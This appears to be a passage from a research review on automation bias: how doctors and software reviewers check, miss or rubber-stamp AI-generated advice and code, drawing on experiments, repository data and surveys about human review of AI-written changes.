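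Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the better algorithm. Their own judgment lowered their accuracy by about ten percentage points, so on this task they relied on the AI too little. Collins also doubts that the accuracy difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort.

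Collins also notices that the two groups read different descriptions of their algorithm. Participants with the better one read that it had been performing "very well" and that the client was "very pleased" with the candidates it selected, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and that the client was "pleased". This is close to an employer's endorsement, so the experiment may partly have tested how strongly an organization vouches for a tool. The experiment can't separate the effect of that endorsement from the effect of the tool's stated accuracy, because both changed together.

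### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical experiments with planted mistakes come closer to measuring missed errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but a short run of good advice still misled even experts on many of the later cases. The experimenters supplied the suggestions, so the results measure how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how any real product performs.

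Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task more like reviewing an artifact. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they ran a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and on average the doctors missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor fixed all four. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and 15 of the 20 doctors let that error through.

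Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that, after the task, 90% of the doctors in the study said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits, while at least 65% missed the error in it. So at least four of the 20 doctors edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An edited draft may look checked in the record even if the doctor changed only the greeting.

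Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. That is plausible, but the study did not compare groups that saw different proportions of faulty drafts. The summaries also describe no group that wrote its own replies, and some of the doctors might have missed the signs of ketoacidosis even without AI drafts.

Doctors at work can also ignore AI drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined records from 75 health professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. But the software also drafted replies to the many messages that staff never answered, so the low rate isn't good evidence of caution. It also doesn't measure how carefully people read the drafts they did use.

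Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

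Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Since only half the cases had errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. Part of the gap may come from the second group missing out on good advice. Because everyone in the trial had access to AI advice, the trial can't show how much worse wrong advice is than none.

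A later study by another team, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), included the missing comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Spain conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it generated them where the doctor couldn't see them, so the researchers could count how often doctors arrived at the assistant's wrong answer on their own.

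When the AI assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time when the suggestion was on the screen and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. The 17-point difference suggests over-reliance but could be chance (P = .09). Without the hidden cases for comparison, all 55.8% might have looked like automation bias, even though doctors and the AI were often making the same mistake independently.

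The assistant still helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant, so the doctors weren't using it to save time. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors working without AI couldn't look anything up, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Newer models have surpassed both, so their error rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the way doctors respond to a wrong suggestion may have changed less.

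### How checking changes with experience

People's ability to check may itself decline if a reliable tool leaves them little to practice on. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a formula for *h*, the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

*h* = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people gain skill ten times as fast as they lose it, they have to handle half of all cases themselves when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 83% when it fails 2% of the time, because a more reliable AI gives them fewer failures to learn from. People may also learn from checking the AI's work, and in the paper's radiology example one assumption about this lowers the required share from 92% to 67%. These numbers come from a model rather than from observed radiologists, but they suggest that a company could save money on reviews for years before noticing that its reviewers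 had become worse at them.

There is better data on how people's habits change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for permission before each action, such as changing a file, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

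The approval figures suggest that people check less, yet they also interrupt more often. Both changes would make sense if people moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something seemed wrong. But part of the rise in interruptions may simply result from approving fewer steps, since someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt.

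Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* treats the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have differed from other users from the start.

It's also unclear how much protection the individual approvals gave. A user who approves hundreds of harmless actions in a row is much like a baggage screener looking for a very rare item, and may be clicking without reading. Dropping the individual approvals might sacrifice little protection if the user watches the agent's work more closely instead. Anthropic's figures don't show whether experienced users were checking too little, because they don't include how many harmful actions new and experienced users let through.

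## Experiments on reviewing code labelled or suggested by AI

Reviewers might treat AI-written code differently because the code itself is different or because they know an AI wrote it. Records of real reviews mix these two effects. A label experiment separates them by showing reviewers the same code and telling some that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. Any difference in how the two groups behave then comes from the label or from chance.

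An experiment that holds the code constant tests only whether knowing that AI was involved makes people check more or less. AI-written code may also be harder to review than a colleague's because there is more of it, or because its mistakes appear in neat, conventional code, and the experiment doesn't measure either effect.

In 2020, before language models wrote much code, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students code changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or an automated repair tool. The students accepted changes less often when they were attributed to the tool, though *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference as small.

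Tang and colleagues later had 28 students check and repair code written by a language model, and disclosed its origin in only some cases. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, disclosure increased some forms of checking and improved performance. This is encouraging, but the students had to fix the code, not just approve it.

### Accepting wrong suggestions

On platforms such as GitHub, someone can answer a reviewer's comment by proposing a rewrite of a few lines, which others can accept or reject with one click. Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested when people accept incorrect rewrites. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed rewrite. The study varied whether the rewrite was correct, whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI, and whether the code was simple or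 complex.

Reviewers accepted wrong rewrites more often when the code was complex, and this effect was statistically supported. The label had no statistically supported effect on what they accepted, and the researchers found no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. At the payments company, the complexity of the retry logic may therefore be a better reason for concern than the AI's name on the change.

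Singh and colleagues had expected this because complex code tires reviewers and leaves them unsure, which makes a ready-made answer more attractive. But reviewers could also have tried just as hard and failed more often, and acceptance decisions alone don't show which happened.

The experiment found no effect of the label, but it could easily have missed a modest one. If half the participants saw a wrong rewrite, split evenly between the two labels, each group would have about 96 people. If the AI label raised acceptance of wrong rewrites from 45% to 55%, an experiment of that size would fail to detect the rise about seven times in ten. A very large effect is therefore unlikely, but the label could still have some effect in either direction.

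### Where reviewers look, and for how long

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations in Europe. Each person reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. The researchers added faults and placed a label above some passages crediting them to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. The same passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

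People looked longer at code with the label. It added about five seconds to the roughly 15 they usually spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage. The label made little difference to passages that people read quickly anyway.

The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. The label had no measurable effect on jump length (an estimate of 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code but were no more thorough.

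The second half of that conclusion seems too strong. The length of eye jumps describes how someone reads but not what they are working out. A reviewer who stops to think about what happens when a bank's response arrives late may barely move their eyes. The researchers cite earlier work in which people who looked at buggy code for longer also found more bugs. They could have checked whether the extra seconds helped by counting how many of the planted faults participants found, but they chose not to score this and told participants so.

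It's also unclear which part of the label people were responding to. The label highlighted the code and gave the date and the prompt (the instruction that had supposedly produced the code). Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some checked the code against it as though it were a list of requirements, and others read it to learn what the code was for. A plain "written by AI" label would give them nothing to compare the code with, so it might hold their attention for less time.

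Of the 32 participants, 20 said they judged all the code by the same criteria. The other 12 changed what they looked for depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it less checked the logic, while those who trusted it more expected the logic to be sound and concentrated on style and consistency. One test manager in the more trusting group reported paying little attention to AI-labelled code unless there was time to spare, yet spent longer on it than on the other code.

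For the payment code, this change in what reviewers look for could matter more than how long they spend. A reviewer who trusts the assistant's logic could spend an extra minute on the forty lines, improve two variable names and still approve the double charge, and a manager monitoring review times would see nothing wrong.

### Ratings of the code and its author

Some experiments ask reviewers for their opinion of the author as well as the code. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 1,026 engineers at a large technology company in China. All of them evaluated the same Python code, but some read that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9% lower, on average, than the others did.

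In an interview with HR Reporter, *'Competence penalty'*, Gai said that women who used AI were judged less competent and men who used it were not penalised, even though reviewers rated the quality of the work the same for both. Reviewers can therefore think less of an author without thinking less of the code, so their competence ratings are poor evidence of how carefully they read it.

Ratings also varied with the reviewers' own use of AI. A year after the company rolled out an AI coding assistant, only 41% of its engineers had tried it, according to Machine Learning Times. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI rated AI-assisted authors 0.46 standard deviations lower, while those who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) summarize these two figures in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, and went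 on to run a similar experiment at Microsoft.

Of the 447 engineers who took part in the Microsoft study in October and November 2025, 97.8% used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and 81.2% used it when reviewing code. Each engineer reviewed four code changes, three of which contained planted bugs, for 1,788 reviews in total. The code's authors were fictional, with names such as Reese and Pat, and were either Level 1 engineers or principal engineers, who are much more senior. The description of each change ended with a sentence that disclosed the use of AI or ruled it out.

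Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 (95% interval −0.130 to +0.061), on a scale where 1 is roughly a standard deviation. The penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on this scale, well outside the interval. The engineers also rated the code the same and left about as many comments with or without disclosure.

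The engineers did give the same code better ratings when told that a principal engineer had written it, by 0.148 for the code and 0.178 for the author's competence. They also judged the code more secure, but they didn't leave measurably fewer comments on it.

Many engineers may have missed the disclosure, which was a single sentence, and this could explain the lack of an AI effect. Butler and colleagues didn't ask about it afterward. At least some engineers did notice, since 28 of the 238 reviews with written feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. If only half had noticed, the effect on those who did would be about twice the estimate. Doubling the interval gives −0.26 to +0.12, which would still narrowly rule out a penalty as large as the Chinese one.

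Comment counts are also a rough measure of checking, because a remark about a variable name counts as much as one about a security hole. Early in the study, some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. The reported outcomes, ratings and comment counts, don't show whether disclosure changed how many planted bugs people found.

### Lost suspicion and reduced scrutiny

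The results from the two companies fit together well. Suppose that 41% of the reviewers at the Chinese company had adopted AI, the same share as among its engineers overall. The average effect there should then be

0.41 × (−0.02) + 0.59 × (−0.46) = −0.28

which is close to the −0.31 that the researchers found. If 97.8% of reviewers use AI, as at Microsoft, the same sum gives

0.978 × (−0.02) + 0.022 × (−0.46) = −0.03

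and Butler and colleagues found −0.034. The match is partly luck, given how wide their interval is and that the two studies didn't measure competence or adoption in quite the same way. But it fits the idea that the penalty fades once reviewers use AI themselves.

Adopters at the Chinese company may have liked AI from the start, in which case using it changed nobody's mind. The Microsoft result is some evidence against this. When nearly everyone uses AI, the users must include many people who would not have adopted it elsewhere, and if they had stayed suspicious, some penalty should have remained. However, the two companies differ in many other ways. In 13 experiments on a range of tasks, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, and that this effect was smaller but still present among people who favored technology. Schilke and Reimann expect the effect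 to persist as AI spreads.

The Microsoft disclosure also described AI as an assistant and named a person as the author, so someone was still answerable for the code. Reviewers may respond differently when an agent submits a change by itself, as the supposed machine did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

If suspicion of AI-written code does fade with use, reviewers may still check it as carefully as any other code. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on a colleague's change and 14 on the same change when it is labelled as AI-written. If he spends 10 minutes on both a year later, he has lost only his extra suspicion. If he instead spends 10 minutes on his colleague's change and 7 on the AI's, his scrutiny of AI-written code has fallen below his usual level, and the fear is that approved tools will lead to this.

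In these label experiments, reviewers checked AI-labelled code more than the same code with a human label, or about as much. The closest result to a drop in checking comes from an earlier eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues. According to Khojah and colleagues, reviewers in that study who believed a patch was machine-generated moved their gaze from the code to the tests. This makes sense if a person wrote the tests, but it's riskier if the tool wrote them too, as the assistant did at the payments company.

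Reviewing AI code as carefully as human code may not be enough if the AI's code has more defects. Suppose 100 changes by people contain 10 defects and 100 changes by an AI contain 20. If reviewers catch 60% of the defects in each set, they miss four in the people's changes and eight in the AI's. If the AI's code has fewer defects, equal scrutiny wastes some of the reviewers' time. The defect rate depends on the tool and the task, and a label experiment can't show which case applies because the code is identical under each label.

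A label experiment would also miss a decline that affected all code equally. Where almost everyone generates code with AI, reviewers may assume that any change is partly AI-written, whatever its description says. If the time they spent on each change had gradually fallen from ten minutes to seven, the experiment would still find no difference between the labels. To detect the decline, researchers would have to give reviewers the same planted bugs several years apart, or compare teams that adopted AI at different times.

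### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

AI tools also review code, so a human reviewer may start with a list of problems that a tool has already flagged. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how this affects the person's own review. In the experiment, 29 professional developers completed 72 reviews of small Java or Python programs. The researchers had planted an average of four issues in each program, ranging from missing documentation to faulty logic.

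Developers did a third of the reviews with no help. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written, reworded with ChatGPT and presented as automatically generated. Developers given either kind of review could delete, edit or add comments before submitting.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
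|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues listed at the start (average) | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews combined | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

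With ChatGPT's help, developers reported more issues overall but didn't find a larger share of the planted ones. Two outside developers judged the additional issues from ChatGPT to be less serious than the planted ones. One of ChatGPT's comments called a method's logic sound and suggested adding explanations to code that was already fairly clear. In another program, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

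The developers mostly commented on lines the AI review had already flagged. Three people who reviewed one program without help raised eight issues in places where only one of them commented. Three people who started from ChatGPT's review of the same program raised only three such issues. A company that assigns two reviewers to a change hopes each will notice things the other misses, but this happens less when both start from the same list of issues.

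Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review biased the developers, who added hardly any planted issues to the ones it had listed. If ChatGPT's misses had been unrelated to the developers' own, finding 42% and 50% separately would have given them about 71% together:

1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

They ended up at 50%. But ChatGPT and the developers may have found largely the same easy issues, so combining them would have added little even if the developers searched as hard as ever. Comparing how often people working alone and people using ChatGPT found the issues it had missed would help tell whether this was the case.

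Developers who received the complete review seem to have gone on looking for other issues. They kept nearly all of the four planted issues and submitted 9.6 on average, so they added between five and six of their own. Developers working without help submitted 7.7 on average, of which about two were planted, so they also found between five and six others. These are rough averages, and they don't show whether the additional issues were equally serious.

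The review times also give no sign that people accepted the AI's comments without checking them. Reviews with AI help took longer on average, probably because people had to read the comments and check them against the code, though the differences could be due to chance. Developers also rejected some of the advice, keeping an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised.

The experiment had only 24 reviews in each condition, too few to reveal much about small effects. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but the uncertainty is large. If people working alone find half the issues, the data are compatible with people finding anywhere from about 33% to 66% with ChatGPT's help. Tufano and colleagues call for replications for this reason.

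GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones miss less, so the complete review may be a better guide to how people behave with today's tools. But it was designed to include every planted issue and no false alarms. It therefore can't show what happens when a reviewer who has come to rely on a very good AI gets one of its rare bad reviews.

### Employer approval in these experiments

None of these researchers varied whether the reviewer's employer had approved the AI tool. Khojah and colleagues came closest, telling all their participants to imagine a company that allowed CodeForgeAI, provided that staff labelled the code it generated. Even with this permission, people looked longer at AI-labelled code than at the same code without a label. But the study had no comparison group that believed the company had never assessed the tool, so nobody can say whether such a group would have looked even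 longer.

The Chinese company had introduced the coding assistant itself, but engineers who hadn't adopted it still gave lower ratings to colleagues who used AI. The company's backing evidently wasn't enough to persuade them. The experiment varied whether the code's author had used AI but not whether the company backed the tool, so it can't show how much lower the ratings would have been without that backing.

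The job titles in the Microsoft study may be a closer parallel to approval. An employer awards a title for past work, and it doesn't guarantee the quality of new code, yet identical code looked better and safer to reviewers when it came with a senior title. Approving a tool could similarly improve how reviewers see its code, but it is harder to guess whether they would then check it less. Some participants in the eye-tracking study said they review changes from senior colleagues less thoroughly, but the engineers at Microsoft left about as many comments on a principal engineer's code as on a beginner's.

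## How AI-written changes are reviewed in real projects

Records of real reviews show what people do under ordinary deadlines but rarely why, because the code, the workload and the person responsible for the change all vary at once.

Most of these records come from open-source projects on GitHub, where contributors choose their own AI tools, usually without vetting by a security office. The reviewer may never have met the contributor. Projects that take a position on AI usually set conditions for contributions instead of approving specific products. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% permitted AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. Open-source data can show how people review AI-written code, but not how an employer's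 approval of a tool affects that review.

### Who reviews the changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analyzed pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of changes that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects. Of 33,596 AI-authored changes, 61.4% got no review. Agents may be especially popular in projects that review very little of anything, which could help explain the high rate.

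When the researchers looked only at projects for which they had both AI-authored and human-authored changes, they found that 28.9% of the AI-authored changes got no review, compared with 34.5% of the human-authored ones. Subtracting these projects from the total leaves 23,980 AI-authored changes in the other projects, of which 74% got no review. So the overall 61.4% comes mostly from projects where the data include no human-authored changes to compare with.

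The paper gives the mix of human and AI reviewers as a percentage of reviewed changes. Recalculating from its counts as a percentage of all changes makes the two groups easier to compare:

| Who reviewed the change | AI-authored (9,616) | Human-authored (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Only people | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Any person (the two rows above) | 30.1% | 30.8% |

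A person took part in reviewing about 30% of changes in both groups, or 2,896 of the AI-authored changes and 1,718 of the human-authored ones. A reader who saw only the fourth row would wrongly conclude that AI reviewers had pushed people out. The share of changes reviewed by people alone is 10.8 points lower for AI-authored changes, but the share reviewed by people and AI together is 10.1 points higher. AI reviewers seem mostly to have joined people who were reviewing anyway, and to have covered some changes that would otherwise have had no review.

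This is evidence against simple substitution, but it doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed the changes, because someone who reads every line and someone who types "looks good to me" each count as one human reviewer. Duma and colleagues also had to treat changes without comments as unreviewed, although a person may have read some of them closely and approved them silently. They didn't control for the size or complexity of the changes.

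The comments differ more than the participation rates. Commands to an agent made up 25.9% of human comments on AI-authored changes, compared with 1.6% on human-authored changes. Apart from these commands and messages to other automated tools, people left about 1.4 comments on each AI-authored change they helped review and about 2.4 on each human-authored one.

That could mean less scrutiny, but a command can also come from a careful review. If the colleague in the payments example wrote "Copilot, fix the case where the bank has already taken the money", he would have found the double charge, but the researchers' classifier would probably still count his comment as steering an agent. He might have made the same point to a human author as a question.

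It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer when an agent opens a pull request, because the developer who gave it the task may be the only person who looks at the result. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found this in 40.1% of agent-authored changes in a different set of GitHub data. The comparable figure for human-authored changes was 21.5%. Independent review was more common for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones if that developer was counted as an independent reviewer, and less common if she was counted as an author checking her own work.

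A company that requires review by a second person would want to count her as the author. Otherwise, in the payments example, her quick look at the forty lines would satisfy the rule, and her colleague would never see them. So even though the rates in Duma and colleagues' data match at 30%, the AI-authored changes could have had fewer independent reviews.

### Longer conversations about AI-written code

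*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Each conversation is a comment thread on a particular block of code. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed AI-generated code than when they reviewed human-written code.

Only 6,519 of the conversations involve a person reviewing AI-generated code. Most of the rest are AI reviews of human-written code or people reviewing each other's code. The average conversation between people had 1.76 comments, so an 11.8% increase is about a fifth of a comment.

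A change may go through more rounds of review because the reviewer is more careful. For example, a reviewer might ask what happens if the first payment went through, get a vague answer and ask again. The code may also be worse, since an equally careful reviewer needs more rounds to get a bad change fixed. Or the agent may be tiresome to deal with, and its replies count toward the total. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to move some work into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one.

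The average length of review conversations could rise even while checking declined. A change that nobody comments on produces no conversation, so if reviewers silently approved most AI-written changes and argued only about the worst ones, the remaining conversations would be longer.

The study also found that after the first round of human review, 47.6% of conversations about human-written code ended with a related code change, compared with 17.5% for AI-generated code. The second figure is lower largely because about two thirds of the conversations about AI-generated code hadn't ended at that point, as the agent had replied. Among those that had ended, about half led to a change (17.5 out of 33.6), which is close to the figure for human-written code.

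When people reviewed human-written code, they opened 31% of conversations by trying to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. For AI-generated code, the figure was 17%. The question that would expose the double charge is of this kind. Reviewers may ask fewer such questions because agents describe their changes more fully, or because reviewers don't expect an agent to be able to give the reason for a change.

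### Whether reviewers relax with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored changes. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

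Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified increase in trust. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned that the agents were good would approve more changes but inspect them just as closely. However, the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as how closely reviewers look. If the code improved, reviewers who still read every line would also approve more and comment less.

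Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. If better agents were the main cause, new and experienced reviewers should both have become more likely to approve changes over time. Approval of human-authored changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Even so, experienced reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the changes they saw. The researchers had no measure of code quality that could settle this.

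Agarwal and colleagues found a trend that seems to go the other way. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-authored changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-authored changes. They present this as the opposite of habituation, but both trends could be real. A project can start sending every AI-written change to a person while its reviewers approve them more readily.

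The AIDev reviews that Yu and colleagues used date from January to July 2025, when projects still commonly skipped human review of agent-authored changes. Duma and colleagues used the same dataset, so their 61.4% figure probably reflects early practices that many projects have since abandoned.

### What reviewers say they do

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about human-authored and AI-authored changes. Of these practitioners, 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored change. If part of a change remained uncertain and they couldn't verify it in time, 19.4% said they would usually block approval of a human-authored change, and 43.9% said they would usually block an AI-authored one.

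Reasoning through the critical cases themselves was the deciding evidence for 55.2% of respondents when the change was AI-authored, compared with 28.5% when it was human-authored. Respondents also gave less weight to test coverage when an AI had written the code. This is the right approach for the payment code, which passed every test.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which appears to draw on the same 239 people, respondents said they were willing to review an AI-authored change provided it was limited in scope, came with a rationale that fitted the project, and had someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

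These answers describe developers' standards more than their behavior. Saying in a questionnaire that you would block a change has no consequences, but blocking one in a real project causes a delay and perhaps an argument. Asking about the two kinds of change side by side also invites people to report a difference. The researchers had email addresses for 3,873 developers and received 261 responses, some possibly through the survey's LinkedIn posts, so fewer than 7% of those developers replied. People with strong views about AI-written code were probably more likely to answer. In the label experiments, by contrast, the effects on checking were mostly small or undetectable.

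Practitioners' online accounts are less reassuring. Agarwal and colleagues analyzed a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review. Some writers say AI's tidy, conventional code makes them less vigilant. One says reviewers see that the code "looks professional" and "approve faster", and another describes senior developers rubber-stamping code with subtle bugs. Other writers treat AI like an overconfident junior developer and read every line.

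This material doesn't show how common either reaction is. The sources include vendors' marketing and perhaps some AI-written text, and the researchers were collecting arguments, not verified events. They used three AI coders to label the passages and told one to look for ways AI might harm review and another to look for ways it might help, so both views were likely to turn up.

The survey and the online accounts can both be accurate, even about the same person. A reviewer who blocks any AI-written change he has doubts about can still approve a defective one if nothing in it raises doubts. The forty lines of payment code look finished, so his policy would not block them.

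### Review capacity inside companies

The volume of code sent to reviewers may matter more than who or what wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories of 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of non-AI changes, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap.

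Suppose, for example, that nine developers submit ten changes each and get 80% of them reviewed, while a tenth uses agents to submit 100 and gets 30% reviewed. Only 54% of all changes are reviewed, but the average of the developers' individual rates is 75%. In the real data, the review rate was below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many agents at once. The lower rate for AI changes therefore seems to come largely from a few very prolific people rather than a general habit of merging AI code without review.

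*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the best data from inside a company. It uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm, from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm paid for Cursor and Claude Code without usage limits, so both were approved tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

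By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Falling percentages of a growing total are easy to misread. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Applying the shares to those totals gives these rough numbers:

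- changes with a written comment from a human reviewer: from 39 to 65
- changes with no human review: from 11 to 99

The total number of reviews with comments therefore rose because there were 50% more reviewers, each writing about as many as before. He and colleagues found the same in the individual records, where the median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. But the number of approvals each reviewer gave without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have kept up their careful work and handled most of the additional changes by approving them without comment.

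The company labelled changes that it attributed to AI, so He and colleagues could compare them with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, labelled changes were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. So there is no sign that reviewers were easier on code because an AI had written it. Instead, review declined for all changes, and a label experiment can't detect that kind of decline.

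The lack of human review was partly a management decision. Toward the end of the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, so a missing human review didn't necessarily mean a reviewer had been careless. By then, about 90% of changes also had the label, leaving few without it for comparison.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, heard about the same pressure from reviewers. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company where AI tools are widely available, and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Asked to compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, developers answered as follows:

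| Change since AI-assisted coding | Yes | The opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to keep up with the volume of reviews | 56% | 22% |
| More often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| More often felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| More often saw a change merged without the review they wanted to give | 19% | 14% |

The last difference is too small to show that unreviewed merges had become more common. The other differences are clear, but they are based on people's memories, and only about 9% of those invited took part. One interviewee said of colleagues in a rush, "They want an approval, they don't want a review."

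Nearly half of these developers say they fall short of their own standard more often than they used to. If they were checking less because they trusted an approved tool, one would instead expect them to think they had checked enough. A shortage of time would have the same effect whether or not the company had approved the AI.

Some interviewees also used to read a change less closely when its author usually wrote code that worked. They can no longer rely on that, because they can't tell how much of the change the author wrote or even read. One said that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get. In the survey, 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. If the developer in the payments example can't say why the retry works as it does, her colleague can learn very little about it from her good reputation.

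There is little evidence on whether more defects escape review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the number of failures could still have risen because each developer was producing more changes. By April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all changes.

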